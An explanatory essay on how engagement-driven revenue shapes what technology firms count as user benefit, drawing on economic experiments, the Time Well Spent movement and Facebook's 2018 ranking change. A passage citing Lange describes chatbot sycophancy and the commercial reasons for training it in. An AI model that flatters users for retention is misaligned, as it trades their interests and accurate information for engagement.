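# How engagement-based revenue biases what technology firms count as user well-being

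## How revenue can influence what a firm counts as benefit

Engagement-based revenue is income that rises when people use a product for longer, more often, or over more months. Social networks, video services, games and, more recently, AI chatbots all earn money this way to some degree. The firms that run them also have a conception of user well-being, meaning what they consider good for the people who use their products. It shows in their mission statements about connection or helpfulness, the metrics their staff use to judge new features, and their decisions about which features to keep.

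A firm that earns more when people keep using its product, and that also decides whether that use is good for them, has a conflict of interest. It is in much the same position as a surgeon who is paid per operation and advises patients on whether to have one. Plenty of surgeons give sound advice, so the conflict does not prove that the firm's judgment is wrong, but it is a reason to examine how the firm reaches that judgment, starting with how it makes money.

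### What each revenue model rewards

Engagement is how much people use a product, according to measures such as time spent, messages sent, clicks, comments or days active. Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a given time, and churn is the share who leave.

For a firm that sells advertising, income is roughly

users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad.

Suppose a service has a million users who each spend 20 hours a month on it and see ten ads an hour. At half a cent per ad, it earns $1 million a month. If the average user spends 22 hours instead, it earns $1.1 million, provided nothing else changes. Other factors may change (more ads per hour can drive people away, and advertisers bid less for inattentive viewers), but time spent is the factor product teams can work on most directly.

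Subscription income per customer is the monthly price times the number of months the customer stays. If the same fraction *c* of the remaining customers leaves each month (the churn rate), the average customer pays for 1 + (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … = 1/*c* months. At $10 a month and 10% churn, a customer stays 10 months on average and brings in $100. At 8% churn, the average customer stays 12.5 months and brings in $125. Cutting churn by two percentage points therefore raises income per customer by 25%, without a price rise or new sign-ups.

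Subscriptions only partly remove the incentives that advertising creates. A subscription firm earns nothing extra from a customer's tenth hour in a week, and it loses a little if it must pay for the computing power behind each use, as with a chatbot. It gains from whatever stops the customer cancelling. Real benefit does that, but so do habit, emotional attachment, years of stored data that the customer would lose, and a cancellation page that is hard to find. The firm receives the same subscription fee in every case. Many firms also combine the models by offering a free service with ads and a paid tier, so they gain from both time spent and retention. Where customers pay by the message or buy extras inside a game, the incentive is closer to that of advertising.

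### From what people do to what is good for them

Whether retention is good for the user depends on what "good" means, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On this view, an evening of short videos was good for the viewer if it felt good compared with what the viewer would otherwise have done.

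Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. They would call the same evening good if it was what the viewer wanted. Because people can want things out of ignorance or impulse, most defenders of this view count only the desires a person would keep if they knew the facts and had thought about them.

According to objective-list theories, certain things, commonly including friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The evening was then good or bad for the viewer depending on how it affected those things.

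Software logs none of these things directly. It has no record of pleasure and hardly any of friendship or knowledge, but it records choices in enormous detail, and choices look like evidence of desire. A firm that tracks behaviour therefore easily adopts the second theory, usually without anyone there having thought about theories of well-being. It does so through revealed preference, the inference from what people do to what they want, and often from there to what is good for them. Either step can fail, because people do things they do not want to do and want things that are bad for them.

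*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines the first step. It opens with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who reasons from behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would move it out of reach. A refill would have been fine if the bowl had held salad, so the host needs to know which kind of food the guest is eating and can't learn that from how much is gone.

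In their model, a user meets a stream of items, such as posts or videos. One part of the user, "system 2", thinks ahead, gets value from items until its interest runs out, and would like to leave at that point. Another part, "system 1", is impulsive. Each item has some probability *p* of triggering system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The model defines the user's welfare by system 2's preferences, which makes it a model of endorsed preference, meaning what a person wants on reflection rather than what they do in the moment.

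Suppose, for example, that each item is worth 1.5 to the user while interest lasts, that interest lasts for ten items on average, and that viewing each item takes time worth 1 to the user elsewhere. Without an impulsive system, the user views ten items on average and is 5 better off. Impulse adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, each of which leaves the user 1 worse off because it takes the same time but provides no value.

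| Chance that an item triggers the impulse to go on | Average items per session | Net value of the session to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 90% | 19, if the user came at all | −4, so the user stays away |

A firm that tracks session length sees steady improvement down the first three rows. Then the user, who can foresee how the evening will go, quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the heaviest users. Suppose the firm had instead made its content more interesting, so that the user's interest lasted for 14 items with no impulse involved. The session would again be 14 items long, but its value to the user would be 7 instead of 1, a difference that session length does not measure.

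The platform in this model has no profit motive. It aims only to make its users happy, and it goes wrong because it infers what they want from their behaviour. The model is stylised, so it does not show how often real services resemble the third row of the table, although Kleinberg and colleagues do cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy for it. They add that online content varies, that appeals to impulse do not always reduce welfare, and that treating all online content as addictive would also be a mistake.

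### The case for treating use as evidence of benefit

There is a serious argument that firms should keep treating behaviour as evidence of benefit, much as they do now. Adults generally stop using things that don't serve them, and they know things about their own jobs, evenings and loneliness that no product team knows. A subscriber who pays $10 for the fourteenth time has had fourteen occasions to stop. Answering a survey takes less commitment. People say they would like more documentaries and then put on a comedy, and it is far from clear that the survey answer was the honest one.

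Any alternative to measuring benefit by use also requires someone to decide what is good for users. If a company's staff decide that an hour of celebrity gossip is worth less than an hour of news, and show less gossip as a result, they substitute their own tastes for those of perhaps a billion people who never asked them to. This is paternalism, the overruling of a competent adult's choice for that adult's supposed good. A firm that measures benefit by use at least keeps its own view of the good life out of the product.

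Much of this holds in the chips model. Without the impulsive system, longer sessions do mean happier users, and that may be close to the truth for products people use deliberately, such as a tax program or a map. Kleinberg and colleagues also choose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A defender of use can reasonably ask why the self who regrets the evening has more authority than the one who enjoyed it, because people can undervalue rest in hindsight.

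Even so, the argument shows only that use is one kind of evidence of benefit, and a firm needs more than that before it can treat more use as more benefit. A customer who renews a paid plan after a reminder email has made something like a considered choice. A viewer whose next video started automatically has made hardly any choice, and a person who stays on a network because all their friends are there has made a choice about the friends. The firm also has no neutral setting to fall back on, since a feed ranked by predicted viewing time already selects for the user. The charge of paternalism does not apply to a firm that asks its users what they would want on reflection and then gives them the means to get it, because the standard is still the users' own.

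### Three charges that critics often run together

A firm can face at least three different accusations when it adds a feature that raises use and leaves people worse off, though critics tend to describe every such case as greed. Evidence for one accusation is often not evidence for another.

A firm makes a knowing trade-off when its decision-makers choose, for gain, an option they believe is worse for users. Proving this requires records showing that an internal study found harm, that a decision-maker had read it, and that the harmful option was chosen for growth or income. Evidence that the outcome was bad for users or profitable for the firm is not enough.

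A second possibility is that the firm wanted to benefit users but measured benefit badly. A proxy metric is a quantity that a firm measures because it is supposed to track something harder to measure, such as benefit, and some proxies track it poorly. The well-meaning platform in the model above makes only this mistake. If this explanation is right, we would expect a charity or a public broadcaster with the same metric to make the same mistake. We would also expect the firm to make errors in both directions, including some that cost it money, and to be ready to drop the metric once someone has shown that it fails.

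The third charge is that the firm has a biased conception of users' good, one it holds sincerely but adopted or kept because it suits revenue. This is the hardest of the three charges to establish. Because the belief is sincere, there will be no incriminating memo, and proving revenue's influence requires showing what the firm would have believed under a different business model. The evidence has to come from patterns across many decisions. If the conception is biased, the firm's errors would favour revenue more often than chance would explain. Staff would require several replications of a finding that threatens engagement but accept a single test for one that favours a launch. The firm's account of what benefits people would change when its business model changed, without new evidence about those people. Firms with similar users but different sources of revenue would hold different views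 of what is good for those users.

The charge against a firm over a single metric can change over time, as when the firm picks a poor proxy in good faith, learns that it is poor, and keeps it. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) identifies when the charge changes. Lange applies to AI developers the duties that fiduciaries such as trustees have when they exercise discretion over someone else's interests, and sorts the developers' metrics into three kinds.

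- Feedback signals that track benefit to the user create no conflict. Optimising for them is what loyalty to the user requires. In a tutoring product, one such signal might be whether students later solve problems unaided.
- Satisfaction metrics, such as a thumbs-up on a reply, are an imperfect stand-in for the user's interests. Relying on them is at first a question of competence. It can become a question of loyalty if the developer knows that the proxy fails and leaves it uncorrected because correction would cost engagement.
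- Engagement metrics tied to retention or monetisation are where the conflict proper lies, because they connect the developer's judgment about the product to an interest of the developer's own.

The scheme is useful because it classifies a number by what it is connected to, whatever it is called. In practice, though, the categories can overlap. A product manager may treat a chatbot's thirty-day return rate as evidence of usefulness, while the finance department uses it to forecast income. Anyone persuaded that use is evidence of benefit will want to put the rate in the first category as well as the third.

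Lange cautions that a flattering chatbot is not on its own a sign that its developer has a biased conception of user benefit. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, arises wherever developers train models on human ratings, because raters reward agreement. It would therefore occur even at a developer with no revenue. A business that depends on attention and retention gives a developer a further reason to train or configure a system to be sycophantic.

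### Four routes from revenue to belief

If people at a firm sincerely believe in their idea of what is good for users, revenue must have influenced that idea. It could plausibly have done so in four ways, and more than one can operate in the same company.

**What gets measured.** A firm has to measure use to charge for it, so logs of ad views, hours and renewals exist from the first day, cover every user and update by the hour. To find out whether the product improved people's lives, the firm would have to survey the same people for months and accept noisy answers. When teams discuss a new feature, they tend to rely on the usage data they already have. After enough of these discussions, "users love it" comes to mean that usage rose, without anyone having to adopt a view about well-being.

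**Which changes survive A/B tests.** In an A/B test, a firm gives randomly chosen users a changed version of its product and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. A team might try a hundred changes in a year and keep those that measurably raise retention or time spent. It would then drop changes that help people but shorten their visits, and keep any that bring people back, whether by helping them or by feeding a compulsion. Within a few years the product consists largely of changes that passed these tests. Staff also base their picture of what users value on those changes, since teams write up their successes as lessons about users. In the model of the impulsive user, engagement climbs until the user quits, so a test that ends after a few weeks can count a change as a success before it drives users away. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even detailed measurements and explicit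 A/B tests have trouble separating good increases in engagement from bad ones. The remedy is to include a measure of benefit in the test, but whether a firm has one depends on the first route.

**Motivated reasoning.** People weigh evidence in favor of their own interests without noticing. The classic experiments come from research on lawsuits. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, and knew they had the same material. They then guessed how much a judge had awarded based on those pages, with a reward for guessing close to the true figure, which was $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

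The reward gave everyone a reason to guess impartially. Half the pairs in the 1997 experiment also wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. In the other half, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, and only 4% failed to settle. In the team's earlier studies, plaintiffs' guesses had been almost twice as large as defendants'. Earlier work had also found that telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected to see it in their opponent but thought they were immune.

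The bias seems to depend on when people learn which side they are on. In a 1995 version of the experiment, whose design is described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some participants learned their side before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Those who knew their side first reached an impasse more often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information, which means that having a stake affects how people read the evidence. Product managers are in the position of the first group, because they learn how the company makes money in their first week and read all the user research afterwards.

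The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role in advance. The effect was substantially smaller, however, and a Bayesian analysis assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) reported a stronger result from a classroom exercise with 391 law students. Each student took a randomly assigned part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading and then predicted the outcome. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the other side. This gap appeared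 after students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case, and a reminder to answer as a neutral observer made no detectable difference.

Spamann avoids calling the bias "motivated" because research has found that such bias persists after people give up the role and, with it, any motive. If anything, this widens the problem for firms, since an employee who owns no shares could also have the bias. The comparison with firms is loose in other respects, because product teams are not opposing their users in a lawsuit and have years to think instead of minutes. But the students were estimating a true figure, the judge's ruling, and a product team never receives an equivalent figure for how much good its product did.

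**Who is hired, promoted and funded.** The last route is selection, which can work without anyone changing their mind. People who already think that users have chosen to spend their time on a product well are more likely to join a company that sells that time. The company promotes people whose features improved its main metric, and investors fund founders whose products are gaining usage. People with doubts leave or end up on teams that cannot stop a launch.

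Spamann describes the same process as a problem for researchers. Practising lawyers' predictions favour their own side, but lawyers also choose which side to work for, so field data cannot separate the effect of having a role from the effect of having chosen it. Experimenters solve this by assigning roles at random. Because companies do not assign roles this way, sorting produces the same result there as motivated reasoning would. Each executive may have honestly formed a view of users' good years before joining, and the view may still be common in the company because the company rewarded people who held it for the revenue they brought in. Interviews showing that every executive was sincere would not be evidence against this explanation.

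## The Time Well Spent movement, 2013 to 2018

Time Well Spent was a campaign by software designers who wanted technology firms to judge products by whether people were glad of the time they spent using them. It began inside Google with Tristan Harris, a designer who had doubts about the industry and at first stayed at the company to argue his case. In 2013 he showed colleagues a slide deck titled *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. The psychologist Paul Marsden later published the transcript as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)*.

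Harris argued that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were steering the attention of millions of people, and that their products exploited well-known weaknesses. People are bad at predicting what a tap will lead to, so someone who opens a notification about a tagged photo does not expect to spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. Unpredictable rewards keep people refreshing their email, much as they keep gamblers at slot machines. Fear of missing one important message stops them from disconnecting. A feed that scrolls without friction gives them no pause in which to decide to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues later modelled similar behaviour as driven by an impulsive "system 1".

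Harris blamed competition more than malice. Successful products exploited these weaknesses, so no firm could stop without sacrificing growth. He made an exception for Google, his employer, which he thought had "fortunate incentives" because its main business was answering searches and letting people get on with their lives. Yet one of the deck's examples is a viewer who follows related videos until 3am on YouTube, which Google owned and which had begun to favour watch time in its recommendations the year before. Harris may only have been flattering an audience he needed, but he may also have absorbed the company's view of itself.

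### Three founders and three diagnoses

Joe Edelman, a designer who had worked on metrics at the hospitality site Couchsurfing, says he coined the phrase "time well spent" in a conversation with Harris that same year. James Williams, another co-founder of the campaign, had worked at Google for more than ten years. The company gave him its highest honour for his work on advertising products, according to CRASSH's *Are digital technologies making politics impossible?*. Harris left Google in 2016 to run Time Well Spent as a nonprofit, and it became the Center for Humane Technology in 2018.

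The founders agreed on the symptoms but explained them differently. Harris (2017), in *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, told a Stanford audience to look past a company's stated mission and examine what the company is beholden to. In another part of the talk, *Questioning What You Do* (2017), he borrowed Upton Sinclair's remark that you can't ask people to question what their salary depends on. He added that it is even harder to get them to question what they believe is their purpose, which amounts to a charge that their conception of what is good for users is biased.

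Edelman put much less weight on revenue. In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)* (2018), he listed the things people commonly blamed, including the advertising business model, and wrote that he didn't think it was that simple. He argued that even a well-intentioned team in the best possible culture would struggle, because software controls how people interact far more tightly than law or custom does. A Twitter user, for example, cannot defy the character limit the way a teenager can defy a dress code.

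Williams's view was closer to Harris's. On Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, he pointed out that people who block advertisements still use a product whose whole design serves advertising. Blocking the ads does not redesign the product around the user's goals.

These explanations lead to different remedies. If Harris was right, a firm that adopted a better metric would be under pressure to drop it as soon as it cost money. Edelman's explanation implies that a firm could stop selling advertising and still waste its users' time.

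### What the movement counted as benefit

Harris described the alternative in a TED talk (Amara's transcript is titled *What does it mean to spend our time well?*). He wanted firms to measure their "net positive contribution to human life", with benefit defined as time that people endorse on reflection. For example, a social network for cooks would count the dinners it led to and the articles people were glad they had read, then subtract the articles they weren't glad they had read and the scrolling they disliked.

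His model was Couchsurfing, which matches travellers with hosts who offer a free place to sleep. From 2007 the site estimated how many hours a guest and host had spent together, asked both how positive the experience had been, and subtracted the time they had spent on the website. If a pair had 20 good hours together after 6 hours of searching and messaging, the score would be 14. If a redesign cut those 6 hours to 2, the score would rise to 18, while a business funded by advertising would lose two-thirds of its viewing time.

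Couchsurfing had advantages that a news feed lacks. It was a nonprofit at the time, a visit is a distinct event that two people can rate, and the benefit happens away from the screen, so all screen time can count against the site. On a feed, the benefit and the waste occur in the same minutes. The formula also favors the site, since it assumes that guests and hosts would otherwise have had no good hours.

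Edelman had a more demanding idea of benefit. He defined values as a person's ideas about how they want to live, especially about which relationships and actions have lasting importance. He considered time well spent when people act in the way they believe in, such as honestly or attentively. In the follow-up essay, *How to Design Social Systems (Without Causing Depression and War)*, he added that people often don't know their values until they have tried them out in real choices and reflected on the result. For example, a teenager may think she wants to be endlessly polite, then try it and find that she doesn't.

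He therefore told designers to stop focusing on users' goals and feelings. He described a dinner at which twelve people each named a value they had lived up to that day, and remarked that none of them had been concerned with happiness. This is awkward for the movement because the evidence that made it famous was a survey about happiness.

### The survey of happy and unhappy users

The data came from Moment, an iPhone app that tracks time spent in other apps and helps people cut down. Its users answered yes or no to the question "Are you happy with your time spent?" for each app. Time Well Spent publicised the results in August 2017 as a survey of 200,000 iPhone users. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 99% of people who used the meditation app Calm, typically for about 10 minutes, were happy with it, while 77% of those who spent more than an hour a day on the dating app Grindr were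 unhappy.

The most widely circulated figures compared happy and unhappy users of the same app. People who were happy with their time on Facebook averaged 22 minutes a day on it, while unhappy users averaged 59. For Instagram, the averages were 26 and 54 minutes. The Internet Health Report, using data from February 2018, gives 18 and 47 minutes for Facebook. It also quotes Moment's founder, Kevin Holesh, as looking for each app's "happiness breaking point".

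The sample is the most obvious weakness. People who install an app to limit their phone use are more likely than others to think they use it too much. The Center acknowledged this selection bias. Far fewer people may also have answered than the headline number suggests. Baer wrote in *The apps that make us happiest* that Moment had usage data for half a million people, and that about 20,000 of them, or 4%, had submitted ratings.

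The two averages also cannot establish a breaking point, because they describe different people. Suppose lonely people use Facebook more and are less happy with most of what they do. Happy users would then average fewer minutes than unhappy ones even if an extra half-hour made no difference to anyone. To find a breaking point, Moment would have had to follow the same people as their use rose and fell, and preferably vary their use at random. Moment also showed people their minutes, so some may have rated that number rather than the time itself.

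Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable* reports that Moment counted time on an app as "well spent" if the app's happy users spent more time on it than its unhappy users did. From January to early August 2017, no app with at least 1,000 ratings passed this test, even though only 4% of Spotify's users were unhappy with their time on it, compared with 61% of Facebook's. The test's flaw is that it ignores how many users are happy. An app that nearly everyone likes can fail if its few unhappy users are heavy users, and an app that most people regret using can pass if its few happy users spend enough time on it. A firm that adopted the test as a target could improve its score by getting satisfied users to stay longer, which would also serve its existing engagement goals.

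Later researchers have split the single question into several. Participants in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) rated their phone use every evening for a week, using separate seven-point scales for how much they regretted it, whether it had exceeded what they intended, and how meaningful it had been. These ratings can differ. For example, a nurse might scroll for longer than planned after a night shift and not regret it. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analysed 34,000 smartphone screenshots to study activity within apps, since one app can contain both a friend's message and a stream of strangers' videos.

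### What people do when they are paid to stop

People's ratings of their time on Facebook don't show what they would have done without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow tested this directly. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. Of the 61% who would do it for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and compared them with the others in that 61%.

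Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day, which participants spent partly watching television alone and partly with friends and family. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the experiment ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

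Half the users had asked for about $100 or more to give up Facebook for four weeks, which suggests, by revealed preference, that they valued it highly. Yet the people who gave it up felt slightly better. Going without Facebook lowered the price they asked for a further period, but only by up to 14%. The result supports the movement's claim that use overstates benefit, but not the view that users get nothing from the product.

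*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, comes closer to measuring time that people would not endorse. About 2,000 Android users installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random group money to use these less for three weeks. That group cut its use by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day below the comparison group in the three weeks after payment stopped, which suggests habit. Another random group could set their own daily limits, without being paid to do so, and used the apps 16% less over 12 weeks. People with no self-control problem would have had little reason to limit their own use.

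From these responses the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on their model, which, like Kleinberg and colleagues', gives priority to what people want when they plan ahead. It also depends on a sample of people willing to install a tracking app. If the estimate is roughly correct, users would have preferred in advance not to spend nearly a third of the time that platforms sell to advertisers. Self-control problems don't explain the other two-thirds, so the movement's talk of minds being hijacked describes that use poorly.

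A person can also use a platform with full self-control and still wish that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth examined this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much they would have to pay each student to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Then they asked how students would value a deactivation that covered both them and the other participants at their university. On average, users would pay $28 to have everyone off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

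Harris had listed fear of missing out as a quirk of individual psychology. For the students, it looks more like an accurate view of their situation, since a student who quits while others stay does miss things. The experiment covered students at a time of life when social networks matter a great deal, and removing TikTok from one campus for a month is different from removing it everywhere. Even so, the experiment identifies a harm that individuals cannot remove by using the app less.

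The effect on mood has turned out to be small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, working with researchers at Meta, reported in 2025 on far larger experiments from before the 2020 election, with around 35,000 people. Those who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.041. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten experiments on social media abstinence, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on positive emotion, negative emotion or life satisfaction. The two results are compatible, because an effect as small as Allcott's would be hard to detect in a pool of that size. They rule out the idea that the average adult would feel much better after a few weeks away. They don't settle whether people would rather have spent the time differently,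 and the evidence on that from self-imposed limits still stands.

### From a new goal to a timer

On January 11, 2018, Zuckerberg announced a change to Facebook's News Feed ranking and wrote that it would help make sure Facebook was "time well spent". He did not credit Harris or Edelman (Houston, 2018, *Peter Houston talks*). According to Newton (2018), in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate*, Zuckerberg meant that research should show people valuing their time on Facebook and feeling better afterwards, while Harris wanted firms to stop measuring success in comments and shares.

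The phone makers followed within months. Google announced its Digital Wellbeing tools in May 2018, and Apple announced Screen Time in June. Both show people how long they spend in each app and let them set daily limits. In August, Facebook and Instagram added their own dashboards, with a reminder that users could set. Marsden presented Google's version as the culmination of five years of thinking since Harris's deck, but it lacked most of what Harris had asked for.

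| Harris's proposals | The phone makers' tools of 2018 |
|---|---|
| Hold back and batch interruptions by default | Grouped notifications and quiet hours, partly left to the user to set up |
| Help people foresee what a tap will cost them | A report of the minutes already spent |
| Add friction where people act on impulse | A daily limit that users set and can override |
| Reduce unpredictable rewards in feeds and inboxes | Nothing equivalent |
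| Judge a product by good hours minus hours spent on it | Nothing equivalent |

The first three rows survived in some form because a phone maker could add them without changing anyone's business model. The last two would have required the firms that run the feeds to change what they were trying to maximise. A timer does not change that aim, so Facebook's ranking system selects posts in the same way during the 30 minutes that a user has allowed, and the user still has to stop when the time is up. The user must rely on a resolution to leave a feed that the firm has refined through thousands of A/B tests. Lukoff (2022), in *Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces*, notes that people fail more often at resisting media use than at resisting any other everyday temptation.

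Timers can help, as the 16% reduction in *Digital Addiction* shows. But in that experiment a new limit took effect only the next day, so people could not raise it in a weak moment, whereas an iPhone user who reaches a limit can dismiss it with a couple of taps. Knowing one's own usage is not enough either. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) followed 25 people who estimated their phone use and then saw the true figures for two weeks. More accurate estimates were associated with more satisfaction and self-control, but also with more stress and more difficulty keeping to goals. A limit on one student's phone also does not free the student from the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, because the student's friends are still on the app.

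### Did the movement invite this?

In *Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself*, published in the Guardian in May 2018, Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel objected that Harris and his colleagues treated a problem of power and profit as one of design, and so left the solution to the companies that had caused it. They also thought that the slogan "Time Well Spent" suited Facebook commercially. A firm can earn more from fewer minutes if those minutes are worth more to advertisers or yield better data. Zuckerberg had said something similar to investors, telling them that changes to the service had cut its use by about 50 million hours a day and that the focus on meaningful connections would make the business stronger in the long term (Nieman Lab, 2018).

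Much in the movement's early texts supports this criticism. In 2013 Harris wrote that change could come only from the top, from large institutions. In his talk he told company leaders that only they could make a new metric the priority, and told users to demand better products as shoppers had demanded organic food. He proposed premium space in app stores for products that deserved it, and Apple and Google would have had to award that space. In his letter to Zuckerberg, Edelman assured him that he believed he was sincere. None of this would have forced a firm to do anything that cost it money.

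The founders could fairly answer that timers were never their aim. Edelman warned Facebook that there would be no easy fix, and that the redesign he had in mind was a bigger change than the move from desktop to mobile. Williams's point about ad blockers applies equally to time limits, since neither changes what the product is for. In *Marginal People on Marginal Time*, a chapter of his 2018 book on attention, he called for incentives that would align technologies' goals with those of their users. By 2019 Harris had largely replaced the old slogan with "human downgrading", a term for a wider set of harms, including polarisation as well as lost time. Edelman has also claimed more success than the critics allow, saying that his survey-based metrics led directly to changes in how Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store rank items. This is his own account, and he doesn't say there how much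 weight the firms gave those metrics when they conflicted with engagement.

The movement's critics are more persuasive about its remedy than about its diagnosis. Harris had said that firms serve what they are beholden to, yet he relied on those firms to choose otherwise. The movement also never settled on a measure that a large platform could use in place of hours spent. Couchsurfing's formula did not suit a feed, Moment's survey was too weak to support the claims based on it, and Edelman's approach relied on values that differed from one user to the next. Facebook could therefore adopt the phrase "time well spent" and decide for itself what to count.

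## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, 2018

In January 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) the goal of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the app. The company cited research on well-being as its reason, including some by its own staff.

### The research on active and passive use

Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the company's case a month earlier in *Hard Questions*, a post on Facebook's blog. They wrote that whether spending time on social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. People tend to feel worse after scrolling through posts without responding (passive use), and better when they message friends and comment on each other's posts (active use). Ginsberg ran research for the Facebook app, and Burke was a social psychologist who had studied such questions for more than ten years.

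Much of their evidence for the benefits came from work Burke had done with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better* (Spice, 2016) describes their study of 1,910 Facebook users in 91 countries, recruited through ads on the site. Participants answered a survey about their well-being each month for three months and let the researchers match their answers with counts of their Facebook activity. Burke and Kraut could then check whether people who received more comments in a month ended it feeling better than their earlier answers predicted. They also estimated how close each participant was to each friend, using a model trained on participants' own ratings of a few friends.

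The gains depended on who wrote and how much effort they made. Burke and Kraut (2016), in *Online or offline*, reported that life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness all improved by 1–3% among people who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends. The improvement was 0.5–1.5% for comments from acquaintances. Likes and broadcasting one's own posts to everyone made no difference. People who read more stories about acquaintances reported about 1% more negative mood, but their other scores did not change.

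In a press release, Carnegie Mellon compared the benefit of comments from friends to that of getting married or having a baby. Burke and Kraut called the effects "all pretty small". Both descriptions can be right, because even major life events change most people's monthly well-being scores only a little.

The study did not assign anyone at random to receive comments. Kraut and Burke (2015) acknowledged in *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being* that a third factor, such as moving house or losing a job, could change both how people use the internet and how they feel. For example, someone who moves back to their home town may hear more from old friends on Facebook and also be happier for unrelated reasons.

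The evidence that passive use does harm was thinner. Ginsberg and Burke cited a University of Michigan experiment that had some students spend 10 minutes reading Facebook and others spend the time posting or talking to friends there. By the end of the day, the readers' mood was worse. They also cited *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well Being*, a study from UC San Diego and Yale, which found that people who clicked on far more links than average, or liked twice as many posts, reported worse mental health. The post listed this result under the harms of passive use, although clicking "like" is hardly passive.

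One of the experiments that Ginsberg and Burke cited as showing a benefit of Facebook involved no social interaction. Stressed students at Cornell felt better about themselves after looking through their own Facebook profiles for five minutes. Ginsberg and Burke also listed as a benefit the follow-up finding that stressed students were twice as likely as others to choose Facebook over YouTube, music or games. That finding shows what the students chose, which is the same kind of evidence as the empty bowl of chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example.

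### What later reviews found

Later reviews found little support for the division of social media use into active and passive. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, reviewed 40 survey studies, which had measured the two kinds of use in 36 different ways. Most of the studies did not find the expected pattern of higher well-being with active use and lower well-being with passive use. Godard and Holtzman (2024) then pooled 141 studies with about 145,000 participants and found that most of the associations were negligible. The clearest association was between active use and feeling supported by people online, which is unsurprising because active use includes talking to them.

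Averages may also hide differences between people. Beyens and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week. After passive use, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt no different. A ranking system that treated scrolling as harmful for everyone would have been wrong about most of this group.

None of this refutes Burke and Kraut's narrower finding, which concerned sentences that close friends had made the effort to write. "Active use" covers much more, including arguments with strangers. Kraut and Burke had reported that, in a survey from the early 2000s, people who used the internet more to talk to strangers became more depressed, while those who used it more to talk to friends and family became less depressed. Facebook's post kept most of these qualifications, but the company had to express them as numbers to use them in a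 ranking system.

### The announcement and the 50 million hours

Zuckerberg announced on January 11 that product managers would aim to help people interact more with friends and family, instead of helping them find relevant content. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, an investigation for the Wall Street Journal, quote his warning that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would go down. He expected the remaining time to be more valuable, and thought this would be good for users and the business in the long run.

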